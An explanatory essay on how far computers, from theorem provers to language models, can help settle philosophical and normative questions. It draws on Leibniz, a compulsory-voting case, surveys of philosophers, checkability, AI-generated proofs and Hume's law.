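# Whether computers can help with philosophical and normative questions

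## Philosophical, normative and scientific questions, and what a computer might do with them

In the 1670s the German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz proposed that people settle disputes about metaphysics, morals and politics by calculating who is right. No machine of his day could do the calculations, and nobody had a notation for them. Computers have since changed how physicists and mathematicians work, and philosophers have begun to use them in their own field, a practice called computational philosophy. How far computers could fulfil Leibniz's hope depends on the kind of question and on what one wants from the computer.

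Leibniz argued for his proposal in *The True Method*, a draft of about 1677 that Lloyd Strickland translated into English in 2021. He asked why mathematicians prove things while everyone else quarrels, and answered that mathematics "carries its own test with it". Anyone who doubts a theorem can try it out in numbers with ink and paper, whereas experiments in physics are expensive and in metaphysics they are impossible. Leibniz noticed that the mathematician's test works on signs, not on things. For example, one can check that 1,677 times 365 makes 612,105 without counting pebbles, by casting out nines, which means adding up the digits of each number until a single digit remains. The two factors reduce to 3 and 5, whose product, 15, reduces to 6, and 612,105 also reduces to 6. A mismatch would prove an error, while a match only makes one less likely. So if people had signs for all their thoughts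 that were as exact as numerals, they could test an argument about anything on paper.

Leibniz called this planned system of signs the universal characteristic. The French logician Louis Couturat collected the relevant passages in *The Logic of Leibniz* (English translation 2012). In one of them, from a letter of 1677, Leibniz wrote that such signs would let us reason in metaphysics and ethics "more or less as in geometry". People who disagreed would take up their pens and propose to calculate the answer, calling in a friend as arbiter if they wanted one.

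He thought calculation would settle matters only as far as reasoning can settle them from the given facts, a condition that people who quote the slogan tend to omit. Where the facts were too few, it would give only the most probable answer. He also assumed that morals depend on metaphysics, on knowledge of God and the soul, and that a secure metaphysics would therefore make ethics secure too. Many later philosophers have denied that facts alone can yield an "ought".

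Leibniz never finished the language, but he did design calculating machines that could multiply and divide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Philosophy* (2020) describes these machines and recounts how his larger plan for one universal method was replaced by separate techniques, each applied to questions that seemed ready for it.

### Four kinds of question

Empirical questions, such as whether aspirin lowers a fever, are about how the world is, and we answer them by observation. Mathematical questions, such as whether there is a largest prime number, are about numbers, shapes and other abstract structures, and we answer them by proof or calculation. Conceptual questions, such as whether a promise made at gunpoint is a promise, are about what a concept covers. Normative questions, such as whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient to spare her fear, are about what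 people ought to do, value or believe.

Scientists mostly work on empirical and mathematical questions. Philosophers mostly work on conceptual and normative ones, along with questions about what exists and what anyone can know, which fit these categories less neatly. The categories also overlap. For example, whether a promise made at gunpoint is a promise is a conceptual question, but people care about it largely because they want to know whether the victim has to keep it, which is a normative question.

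### What "being of use" can mean

Suppose someone believes that breaking a promise is always wrong, that letting a stranger die whom one could easily save is always wrong, and that in every situation at least one course of action is not wrong. On Tuesday she finds that she can save a stranger only by breaking a promise. A computer might be of use to her in five different ways:

1. It could settle the question, by establishing which of her beliefs is false.
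2. It could draw consequences from her premises: given her first two beliefs and the facts about Tuesday, whatever she does will be wrong.
3. It could find the inconsistency, since that consequence contradicts her third belief.
4. It could supply an argument or an objection that she had not thought of, for instance that promises carry unspoken exceptions for emergencies.
5. It could give advice: save the stranger.

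A computer can do one of these things without doing the others. For example, a program can detect the contradiction without determining which belief she should give up. Advice can be good even if the adviser hasn't settled the question, and an objection can be useful even if it turns out to fail, because she will do the judging. Much of the disagreement about whether computers can "do philosophy" arises because one side means the first item on the list and the other means the third or fourth.

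Computer programs also differ in the tasks they suit. A theorem prover searches for a proof of a statement from given axioms. A SAT solver, a closely related program, decides whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all hold together. Both are suited to drawing consequences and looking for contradictions.

A simulation computes what happens when many simulated people follow given rules of behaviour. In a model by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses as its introductory example, each person holds an opinion represented by a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly moves to the average of all opinions close enough to their own. In typical runs, the population splits into two permanent camps if "close enough" means within 0.15, and reaches a consensus if it means within 0.25.

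A language model is a program that is trained on large amounts of text and replies to text with text. It is the only one of these machines that accepts questions in ordinary words and responds with arguments, objections and advice.

### An example: should voting be compulsory?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (2016) lists whether compulsory voting is justified as one of six major questions about voting. That question contains at least four questions of different kinds: how compulsion affects turnout; how the change in turnout affects the distribution of seats; whether staying at home on election day is a liberty, as speaking one's mind is; and, if it is, how much extra turnout would justify taking it away.

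The effect of compulsory voting on turnout is an empirical matter. According to International IDEA's *Chile* (2025), turnout in Chile's presidential elections was 47.3 percent in November 2021, when voting was voluntary, and 85.3 percent in November 2025, when it was compulsory. This comparison is crude, since much else can change in four years. Researchers can make a better one in Australia and Austria, where states changed the law at different times, by comparing states with and without compulsion. For Australia, Fowler (2013), in *Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout*, put the gain at 24 percentage points. For Austria, where the authorities only weakly enforced the fines, Hoffman, León and Lombardi, in *Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending*, put it at roughly 10. The size of the effect varies from place to place, but nobody doubts that it exists or that computers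 help to measure it.

Working out how compulsory voting affects seats is partly pure calculation. Suppose an invented district has 100,000 registered voters and five seats, allocated by the D'Hondt rule, which divides each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on and gives the seats to the five largest results. Under voluntary voting, 50,000 people turn out, and parties A, B and C receive 25,000, 15,000 and 10,000 votes. The five largest results are 25,000 (A), 15,000 (B), 12,500 (A), 10,000 (C) and 8,333 (A), so A wins three seats and B and C win one each. If voting becomes compulsory and another 35,000 people vote, 10,000 for A, 15,000 for B and 10,000 for C, the totals become 35,000, 30,000 and 20,000. A then loses a seat to B, leaving A with two, B with two and C with one. If the new voters had split in the same proportions as the old ones, the seats would not have changed.

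Any computer can calculate the seats from the votes, but it can't work out from the rule how the people compulsory voting brings out will vote, and the evidence on that conflicts. Fowler found that compulsion raised the Australian Labor Party's share of votes and seats by 7 to 10 points. *Does compulsory voting increase support for leftist policy?* (Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid, 2016) suggests that the left might gain because compulsion backed by penalties brings out citizens at the bottom of the income distribution. But Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that compulsion changed election results in Austria, where the people it brought out tended to be non-partisan, uninterested in politics and uninformed. In Chile, voting was voluntary when citizens elected a constitutional assembly in April 2021, but mandatory in the September 2022 referendum that rejected the resulting far-left draft.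 Some analysts attribute the rejection to the change of rule, according to Review of Democracy's *Chile Chooses Between Extremes* (2025), which concludes that the Chilean case challenges the familiar idea that compulsion favours the left. This is weak evidence, because the two votes were on different questions and habitual voters may also have disliked the draft. Still, the Austrian result alone is reason enough to avoid using the Australian figure in another country's seat calculation.

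The size of the effect on voting depends on whether handing in a spoiled ballot counts as voting. In Chile's 2025 parliamentary election, a fifth of the ballots were invalid, twice the rate of 2021, according to the news and analysis site Latinoamérica21. If the turnout figures above also hold for that election, about 68 percent of registered voters cast a valid ballot, up from about 43 percent four years earlier. That is a rise of about 26 points, compared with 38 in the headline figures. If a spoiled ballot is not a vote, the smaller figure is the effect on voting, and the law compels people to attend but leaves them free not to vote.

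Another question is whether abstaining is a liberty at all. Is the right to vote more like the right to marry, which includes the right to stay single, or a citizen's right to sit on a jury, which does not usually include a right to refuse? A person might also have both a moral duty to vote and a right that the state not force her to do it. A theorem prover could confirm that those two claims are compatible once someone had defined "duty" and "right" for it, but the parties would go on arguing about whether those definitions were correct.

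The last step is to weigh these considerations against each other. Annabelle Lever, a political philosopher, observes in *Is Compulsory Voting Justified?* (2009) that the usual case for compulsory voting mixes principle with political calculation. She thinks there is good reason to worry about falling and unequal turnout, but concludes that compulsion is generally unjustified. In *Should Voting Be Compulsory?* (2018), she and Alexandru Volacu again find that the arguments for compulsion generally fail, but allow that certain special cases might be different. A defender of compulsion could accept every figure given above and still disagree. The figures do not establish how large a rise in turnout would justify a loss of liberty, and people dispute whether a computer could answer that question with any authority.

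Short of that, it could check whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises. One argument for compulsory voting is that high turnout is enough to secure equal representation, and compulsory voting is enough to secure high turnout, so equal representation requires compulsory voting. If C stands for compulsory voting, T for high turnout and E for equal representation, the premises are "if C then T" and "if T then E", and the conclusion is "if E then C". A solver would immediately reject this argument by producing a case where both premises hold but the conclusion fails, because turnout is high and representation is equal without compulsory voting. The premises support only the claim that compulsory voting would be one way to get equal representation. A country that got high turnout by holding elections on a public holiday would not need it. Rejecting the argument is progress, but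 compulsory voting remains an open question because its defenders may have other arguments.

### How far philosophers disagree

People who spend their careers on normative questions have not converged on the answers. The best figures are in *Philosophers on Philosophy* by Bourget and Chalmers (2023), who invited 7,685 academic philosophers in autumn 2020 to answer up to 100 questions; 1,785 (23 percent) completed the survey. The table gives the percentage of those answering each question who accepted or leaned toward each answer, with a rough gloss on each position. Respondents could endorse more than one answer, so the percentages for some questions add up to more than 100.

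| Question | Position | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Normative ethics | Virtue ethics (morality is at bottom about good character) | 37.0% |
| | Deontology (some duties bind even when breaking them would do more good) | 32.1% |
| | Consequentialism (the right act is the one with the best results) | 30.6% |
| | Other | 18.2% |
| Status of morality | Moral realism (there are moral facts, whatever anyone thinks of them) | 62.1% |
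| | Moral anti-realism | 26.1% |
| | Other | 11.8% |
| Political philosophy | Egalitarianism (equality comes first) | 44.0% |
| | Communitarianism (community and its shared values come first) | 27.3% |
| | Libertarianism (individual liberty and property come first) | 13.4% |
| | Other | 20.5% |

The survey's respondents were self-selected, and most work in the analytic tradition of the English-speaking world. The survey also left out questions from non-Western traditions. Respondents largely agreed about some particular cases: 81.7 percent considered first-trimester abortion permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75.1 percent considered capital punishment impermissible. Philosophers can therefore agree on a verdict while disagreeing about the theory behind it, although this agreement may reflect who becomes a philosopher as much as what philosophers have found out.

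Philosophers do not seem to come much closer to agreement over time. Bourget and Chalmers compared the answers of people who took part in both the 2009 and 2020 surveys, and most positions had gained or lost less than two percentage points in relative strength. These are net figures, in which opposite changes of mind cancel out, but they fit the common impression that philosophers seldom change their views.

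One explanation for such lasting disagreement is that the questions are hard. A question can have one right answer even if able people fail to find it for centuries. Mathematicians, for example, needed more than 350 years to prove Fermat's last theorem. The other explanation is that the questions have no single answer, because the answer depends on values that differ from person to person, and nothing makes one set of values correct. This second explanation fits naturally with anti-realism, though not all anti-realists accept it. The survey results don't show which explanation is right, and the figures on moral realism suggest that philosophers are divided about this as well.

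In *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect* (2024), Grace Helton describes an extreme version of the view that philosophical questions are hard. On this version, present methods are so unfit that no amount of work with them could produce philosophical knowledge, much as no amount of work before the rise of science could have produced chemistry. She finds this unappealing and proposes a way to avoid it. She imagines two communities of thousands of philosophers, both centuries old, one that broadly agrees on the fundamental questions and one that never does. She argues that the community that agrees is the one that seems to have gone wrong. If she is right, philosophers should not treat agreement as the mark of success. The questions could still each have a single answer, since people can go on disagreeing about something that is true.

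How much a computer can help depends on which explanation is right. If the questions are merely hard, a computer that reasons for longer than people do, or in a different way, might settle some of them, provided that someone could recognise the right answer. If a question has no single answer, no computer can settle it, but a person could still use one to work out what her values imply and where they conflict.

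## Why some questions can be settled by calculation and testing

A computer's correct answer to a hard question is of little use if nobody can tell that it is correct. In some fields, anyone who doubts an answer can test it, for example by substituting a solution back into an equation or by boiling a liquid to check its reported boiling point. A question is checkable if competent people accept some procedure for testing a proposed answer, such as a measurement, a calculation or a proof check, and accept the result even when they had hoped for a different one. A vote among experts doesn't qualify, because the losing side has no reason to think it has been refuted.

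### What checkability is not

Checkable questions can be extremely hard to answer. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993, after centuries of failed attempts by others. Within months a referee found a gap in it. Wiles agreed, and he and Richard Taylor repaired the proof in 1994. By contrast, the question of whether torturing a child for fun is wrong is easy, and people are sure of the answer, but they have no measurement or calculation that would test it.

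Being able to check an answer is different from being able to compute it. A question is computable if some program would give the right answer to every instance of it in a finite time. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single program can determine, for all programs, whether they eventually stop. But if someone claims that a particular program stops after a thousand steps, anyone can check by running it for a thousand steps. Whether White can always force a win at chess is computable in principle, because the game is finite, but the calculation would take too long for anyone to carry out. If a machine gave the answer that White wins, we would have no way to test it.

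A question can have a true answer that nobody can check. Rapaport (1982), in *Unsolvable Problems and Philosophical Progress*, gives the example of the exact time he began writing a certain sentence, which no clock recorded. Another example is the contents of a document that vanished without a copy. So a philosophical question may have an answer even if philosophers have no way to check it.

### Finding an answer and checking it

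Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 1,022,117. You could divide it by each prime number in turn. The 168 primes below 1,000 all leave a remainder, and the next one, 1,009, goes in exactly 1,013 times. Finding the answer this way takes 169 divisions, but checking it takes one multiplication. The gap widens as the numbers grow. A phone can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in any useful time. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on this difficulty.

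NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly without being given such evidence. Most experts believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean that finding an answer is sometimes unavoidably harder than checking one, but nobody has proved it.

One of the most studied of these problems is 3-SAT, in which a solver must meet a list of conditions that each involve at most three yes-or-no choices. With 50 choices there are about 1.1 quadrillion combinations, though testing any one of them takes a single read through the conditions. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, the time needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst cases grows exponentially with the number of choices. Hundreds of papers rely on the hypothesis, according to Engadget's *OpenAI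 announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (2026). On 26 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved it by finding a faster method. According to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, the experts examining the result include two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, and the group has stressed that its involvement is not a certification. Even if the result holds, the faster method could take an enormous time, and the question of P and NP would remain open.

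Some checks can prove that a solution exists but can't prove that there is none. If a combination of choices meets every condition, it is a solution, but if it fails, another combination may still work.

### How a machine improves by means of a checker

The gap between finding and checking lets a machine learn to solve problems that its trainers can't solve themselves. Reinforcement learning, the usual method, goes roughly as follows:

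1. The researchers give a language model a problem and have it write, say, 100 attempts. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. An automatic test marks each attempt. Suppose that three pass.
3. The training program adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the steps in those three attempts become slightly more likely in future, and the steps in the other 97 slightly less likely.
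4. The researchers repeat this with many other problems and move on to harder ones once the model passes more often.

An OpenAI researcher told Scientific American that repeatedly reinforcing good behaviour and discouraging bad makes a model more likely to behave well. Nobody has to show the model a solution, but some of its attempts have to succeed, because if 100 attempts all fail there is nothing to reinforce. The test also has to be hard to fool, since one that checks only the final number will reward a lucky guess or a bad argument that happens to reach the right answer. In the same conversation, the researchers conceded that the tasks people associate with human-level AI "won't be easy to judge as correct or not".

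A checker is useful after training as well, since people can run a model on thousands of problems and keep only what passes.

### What machines have done in mathematics and physics

Researchers used to measure the mathematical ability of language models mainly with benchmarks, which are sets of problems with an answer key. A program can mark the answers to FrontierMath, one such benchmark. *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI turned increasingly to unsolved problems because its models' scores on its existing maths benchmarks had little room left to rise.

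Unsolved problems have no answer key, so someone has to check the proof itself, which can be slow. In February 2026 OpenAI tried ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. The alternative is a proof assistant such as Lean. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a program checks that each step follows from the ones before. The writer can leave out a step for the time being by marking it "sorry".

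In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten problems that had each been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files for the ten contained no "sorry", the placeholder Lean accepts in place of a missing proof. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that a newer model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September.

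On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on fewer than one in ten. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. It is natural to infer that training against a checker produced this ability, but the announcement doesn't describe how OpenAI trained the model.

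About 42 percent of the main results came with a Lean version. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors, and some did. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised fourteen more. These 17 manuscripts are about 2 percent of the 722, but they include only those in which someone had noticed something to correct. According to remarks in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he expects some of the proofs that have no Lean version to contain errors, possibly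 serious ones.

Lean checks whether a proof is valid, but a valid proof may establish something trivial or already known, or differ from the proof people think they are reading. In September OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean version didn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

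A result from theoretical physics shows how much checking remains for people to do. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions match experiments extremely well. Mathematicians also want a proof that the theory "exists", which roughly means that its equations define something consistent without approximations. On 26 October OpenAI announced such a proof, and on 10 November a committee of five physicists said it was satisfied with it. The Lean version has about a million lines. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* (2026) reports that the committee members "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary mathematical prose.

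The committee members didn't need to follow the million lines because a computer had checked them. They said in a statement of 3 November that they spent their time on whether the definitions and the theorem were the standard ones. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) later called this the hard question in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. For example, someone could promise to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, then prove without error only that infinitely many are. The problem here was milder because the first formal theorem was only a little too weak to establish that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, which the submission passed.

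Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, denies in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) that the material solves half of the official prize problem, which asks for existence and for a further property called the mass gap. Everyone agrees that the mass gap is still unproved. But Woit disputes what the theorem amounts to, and running Lean again won't settle that.

Checking this proof also took longer than the factoring example would suggest. OpenAI's announcement, which Woit quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), dates the prose proof to 9 September and the completed Lean version to 16 October. Putting the proof into a checkable form therefore took more than five weeks, and the committee took another two weeks.

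Still, checking succeeded in the Yang–Mills case. Competent people accept the machine's check of a million lines, and only a much shorter statement is left to argue about. Physicists had also tested the theory by comparing its predictions with measurements. This is why Edward Witten, who helped to formulate the prize problem, calls the proof a very important milestone but doubts that it will change how physicists work.

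### Does the line run between science and philosophy?

One might conclude that scientific questions are checkable and philosophical ones aren't. Several cases don't fit.

Quantum mechanics predicts the results of experiments on atoms and light very accurately, but physicists disagree about what it describes. According to the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. According to the pilot-wave interpretation, there is one world, where a wave steers particles that always have definite positions. Both give the same predictions for the experiments physicists can perform, so testing can't currently decide between them. Other proposals add a physical process that makes the wave collapse. These predict slightly different results, which physicists have begun to test.

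Cosmology offers a simpler example. Light from sufficiently distant regions hasn't had time to reach us, and because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, light now leaving some of them never will. Whether those regions contain galaxies now is a question of fact, but cosmologists can't check the answer directly and have to extrapolate from what they can see.

Even mathematicians sometimes replace a question with one they can answer. The continuum hypothesis says that no infinite collection is larger than the collection of whole numbers and smaller than the collection of all points on a line. Rapaport notes that instead of asking whether this is true, mathematicians ask whether it follows from the standard axioms of set theory or contradicts them. They have proved that it does neither. But someone who wanted to know whether the hypothesis is true may feel that they have changed the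 subject. Rapaport compares this person to a child who asks for the largest number and learns that there isn't one. The child may accept this and still want an answer to the original question.

Some philosophical questions have accepted tests, including whether a conclusion follows from its premises, at least once the argument is stated precisely. The argument that equal representation requires compulsory voting failed such a test.

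Definitions can also be tested, up to a point. Many philosophers once defined knowledge as true belief held for good reason. Suppose a woman believes it is three o'clock because a station clock says so. It is three o'clock, and she has good reason to trust the clock, but it stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and well supported, yet most philosophers would say that she doesn't know the time. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who used two of them to attack the definition in 1963.

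If the woman doesn't know the time, the definition is wrong, and a program could confirm that inference. But the claim that she doesn't know it rests on a judgment that most competent people share and some reject, so the Gettier case is a weaker check than a multiplication. It can also show only that a definition is wrong, since a definition that survives every known counterexample may fail the next one. Philosophers have proposed many repairs since 1963 and haven't agreed on any. This seems typical of the checks available in philosophy, which are better at eliminating answers than at establishing one.

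Distinguishing questions that can be checked from those that can't is therefore more useful than distinguishing science from philosophy, and both fields contain both kinds. The two distinctions do overlap, partly because people tend to stop counting a question as philosophy once someone finds a test for it. Ancient Greek philosophers argued about whether matter consists of atoms, but the question had long belonged to physics and chemistry by the time Jean Perrin's measurements persuaded most of the remaining doubters in the early twentieth century. Philosophy tends to be left with the questions nobody has yet found a test for, but that doesn't mean nobody ever will.

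### Why philosophy lacks a checker

Rapaport thinks philosophers disagree because they don't share enough premises. He was replying to Benson Mates, who argued in 1981 that the traditional problems of philosophy make sense but are absolutely insoluble. Mates observed that for every step of a philosophical argument, someone thinks that step is the mistake while the great majority think it is fine, so no solution comes close to general acceptance. Rapaport answered that general acceptance is a poor guide to correctness. Scientists once accepted Newtonian physics, which turned out to be false, and geologists were slow to accept Alfred Wegener's correct idea that continents move.

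In Rapaport's view, every solution S to a problem has the form "if A, then S", where A is a set of background principles. Suppose Anna orders tea because she wants it, and nobody is forcing her. Whether she chose freely depends on A. If A includes the principles that every event has an earlier cause and that a free choice has none, it follows that she didn't. If A includes the principle that a choice is free when it comes from the person's own wishes and nobody forces it on her, it follows that she did. A theorem prover could confirm both inferences, but it couldn't determine which A to accept.

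Mathematical theorems are conditional as well, because they depend on axioms. Rapaport says the difference is that almost all mathematicians accept the axioms and can therefore ignore the "if". He thinks that philosophers make progress whenever they find out which principles a person would have to accept to have a given solution. If he is right, computers can already help philosophy progress by working out which conclusions follow from which principles.

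This account fits mathematics well, but it is less convincing when Rapaport extends it to science. He says that the only real difference between solvable and unsolvable problems is the acceptability of their assumptions. But physicists' assumptions have consequences for what instruments will show, and a physicist who keeps an assumption after readings contradict it must explain why. No instrument reading counts for or against the principle that a free choice has no earlier cause. Rapaport also has little to offer someone choosing between principles. Where the reasons on both sides are equally good, he thinks it would not be irrational to commit to one by tossing a coin, which would give Anna an answer but no reason to believe it.

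In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), the computer engineer Wei Dai describes philosophy as what people do with questions for which they have no established method. He suggests that it may be able to solve any problem, but it is painfully slow, and some of its problems still have no final solution after thousands of years of work. It has therefore been most useful when people used it to find faster methods. For example, people worked out how to do science instead of answering scientific questions one at a time by philosophical argument.

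Dai contrasts how debates end in mathematics and philosophy. A proof ends a mathematical debate, perhaps after another round or two of finding and fixing mistakes, which he likens to the complexity class NP. In philosophy every argument invites a reply, which invites another, and no number of rounds may be enough to settle the matter. He compares this with an imaginary computer, devised by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can change its output. It counts as having solved a problem if it eventually stops making changes and its last answer is right. An observer might see it print 17, replace that with 23 and then return to 17, but would never know whether the current answer was final. If philosophy works like this, a faster computer would reach the right answer sooner, but we still couldn't tell when it had done so.

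Dai's weakest claim is that philosophy is a general method for solving problems. He supports it mainly by saying that we seem to have no reason to think otherwise. A commenter on the post objected that philosophers are good at asking questions and at separating out manageable parts for a science to answer, but bad at finding answers themselves. The history of atoms fits that description at least as well as it fits Dai's. But his point about mathematics doesn't depend on philosophy being a general method.

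If philosophical questions are hard to settle because people start from different principles, as Rapaport suggests, they will stay hard to settle for as long as those differences last, however well we come to understand philosophical reasoning. If they are hard to settle because nobody has made the method explicit, as Dai suggests, someone might do so one day, and Dai hopes we will eventually understand philosophy as well as we now understand mathematics and science. Both explanations could be partly right. Disagreement about free will seems to come from different starting principles. But people who share their principles may also be unsure what to conclude, for instance when none of those principles seems to cover a new kind of case.

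Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, rejects the idea that philosophy has a special problem of method. Chen (2022), in *Philosophy as a Cognitive Enterprise*, sets out his view and largely endorses it. In his view, philosophers who study time or knowledge are investigating time and knowledge themselves, not merely our words or concepts for them. They work mostly from an armchair, as mathematicians do, using deduction and abduction. Abduction means accepting the theory that best explains the evidence, as a doctor does when she infers an illness from a set of symptoms, or a philosopher does when he prefers one definition of knowledge because it makes better sense of the stopped clock and similar cases. Like many scientists, philosophers make progress largely by building better models.

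The hard cases above support Williamson to some extent. A physicist who prefers one interpretation of quantum mechanics because it is simpler or explains more is reasoning much as a philosopher does, and an experiment is just as unlikely to settle the matter. But fields that reason in the same way can differ in how well their conclusions can be checked. A scientist who has chosen a theory by abduction can often derive a new prediction from it and test it, whereas a philosopher usually has to rely on another judgment about another case, made by people who may already have taken sides. The comparison with mathematics doesn't remove this difference, because mathematicians have proofs from axioms that nearly all of them accept.

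The difference is greatest for questions about what people ought to do. Chen thinks it specious to say that science deals with what is and philosophy with what should be, and he is right that philosophers also ask what there is. But we can only measure what is the case, so testing a claim about what should be the case takes more than measurement.

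## Why facts and calculation do not by themselves yield an "ought"

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it, Ada and Ben. A program trained on thousands of past transplants predicts that the kidney would give Ada twelve more years of life and Ben eight, but Ben has waited two years longer. Ada should get the kidney if it ought to go to whoever would gain the most years, while Ben should get it if it ought to go to whoever has waited longest. More accurate predictions wouldn't settle which rule the hospital ought to follow.

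Each of those rules is a normative premise, a premise that says what ought to be or what is good. Cases like this suggest an argument that computers can't answer normative questions on their own:

- Computers process data and derive consequences.
- No set of purely factual premises entails a substantive normative conclusion, such as that Ada ought to get the kidney.
- Therefore a computer can reach such a conclusion only if it gets a normative premise from outside.

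The claim about computers is true of theorem provers and simulations. Language models are a less clear case. They can produce normative premises that no user gave them, but they learned to do so from text full of people's moral opinions.

If facts alone don't entail an "ought", a doctor can't deduce one from them any more than a computer can. People may get their normative premises by adjusting their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit, and they could give a computer the same starting points.

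### Hume's law and Prior's counterexample

Hume's law is the claim that facts alone entail no "ought". It is named after a passage in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume noticed that writers on morality begin with claims about what is or is not the case, concerning God or human affairs, and then switch without comment to claims about what ought to be. He objected that "ought" expresses a new relation, and that these writers should give a reason for deducing it from claims "entirely different from it". He didn't prove that nobody could give one.

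In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior showed that Hume's law is false if we state it this simply. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of a book of the same name, sets out a version of his argument. It begins with a fact:

- Tea-drinking is common in England.
- So either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This is valid, because "A" always entails "A or B". If the either-or sentence is normative, we have derived a normative conclusion from a fact. If it isn't normative, we can use it as a factual premise in another argument:

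- Tea-drinking is not common in England.
- Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
- So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This argument is also valid, and its conclusion is certainly normative. So whichever way we classify the either-or sentence, one of the two arguments breaks Hume's law.

Nobody could use these arguments to find out what to do. Someone who believes the either-or sentence only because she thinks tea-drinking is common should stop believing it when she learns that tea-drinking isn't common. But the arguments are still valid counterexamples to the law, so the law needs restating.

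### Russell's repair

In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, the philosopher Gillian Russell restates the law using a test for whether a sentence is normative. She starts with a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, and marks some of them as ideal. "Ada ought to get the kidney" is true if Ada gets it in every ideal world. Russell defines a sentence as normative if changing only which worlds are marked as ideal can turn it from true to false. The sentence about Ada meets this definition, since marking a world where she doesn't get the kidney as ideal would make it false. "Ben has waited longer" is not normative, because changing the marks doesn't affect how long he has waited.

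With this test we can prove that the hospital's data don't entail that Ada ought to get the kidney:

1. Take a case in which the data are correct and Ada gets the kidney in every ideal world. The premises and the conclusion are both true.
2. Move the marks so that only worlds in which Ben gets the kidney are ideal.
3. The data are still correct, but the conclusion is now false.
4. An argument is invalid if its premises can be true while its conclusion is false.

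If we add the premise that the kidney ought to go to whoever would gain the most years, the proof no longer works, because moving the marks makes that premise false too.

Prior's either-or sentence is also normative on this test, because the sentence's truth depends on which worlds are ideal where tea-drinking is uncommon. The argument that ends with the shooting therefore has a normative premise and doesn't break the law. An earlier attempt, Greg Restall and Russell's *Barriers to Consequence* (2010), counted such sentences as neither normative nor descriptive, so its version of the law didn't cover arguments that end in one.

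The tea-drinking argument does derive a normative sentence from a fact, so Russell adds an exception. Descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion unless their truth guarantees it no matter which worlds are marked as ideal. The argument falls under this exception because, if tea-drinking is common, its either-or conclusion is true whichever worlds are marked.

The same exception covers a more useful inference, which George Mavrodes raised in 1964. If "ought" implies "can", and the kidney can't reach Ada in time, then it's not the case that she ought to get it. A computer with a map and a timetable could work this out. Russell accepts the inference as valid, because in her logic an ideal world must be possible. But a conclusion that holds wherever the marks go can't favour one open option over another, so it isn't substantive in the sense that the argument about computers requires.

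Russell proves several other "barriers" in the same way. For example, claims about the past don't entail claims about the future, and claims about particular things don't entail claims about all things of that kind. Pigden infers that Hume's law doesn't support the view that moral claims are neither true nor false. Nobody thinks that claims about the future lack a truth value just because the past doesn't entail them.

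The argument about computers has a gap, because facts can be good evidence for a conclusion without entailing it. Meteorologists predict tomorrow's weather well from past weather, even though the past doesn't entail the future. Some facts might likewise be good evidence that Ada ought to get the kidney. But we can test a forecast against tomorrow's weather, whereas we can test a moral conclusion only against other moral judgments. A program that learned to infer what ought to be from what is would need moral judgments to learn from, and these would serve as the missing premise.

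### What if moral facts are natural facts?

Moral naturalists hold that moral facts are natural facts, the kind scientists study. On one simple version, goodness is pleasure, just as water is H₂O. If so, a computer that could use brain scans and questionnaires to work out how much pleasure a policy produces would thereby work out how good the policy is.

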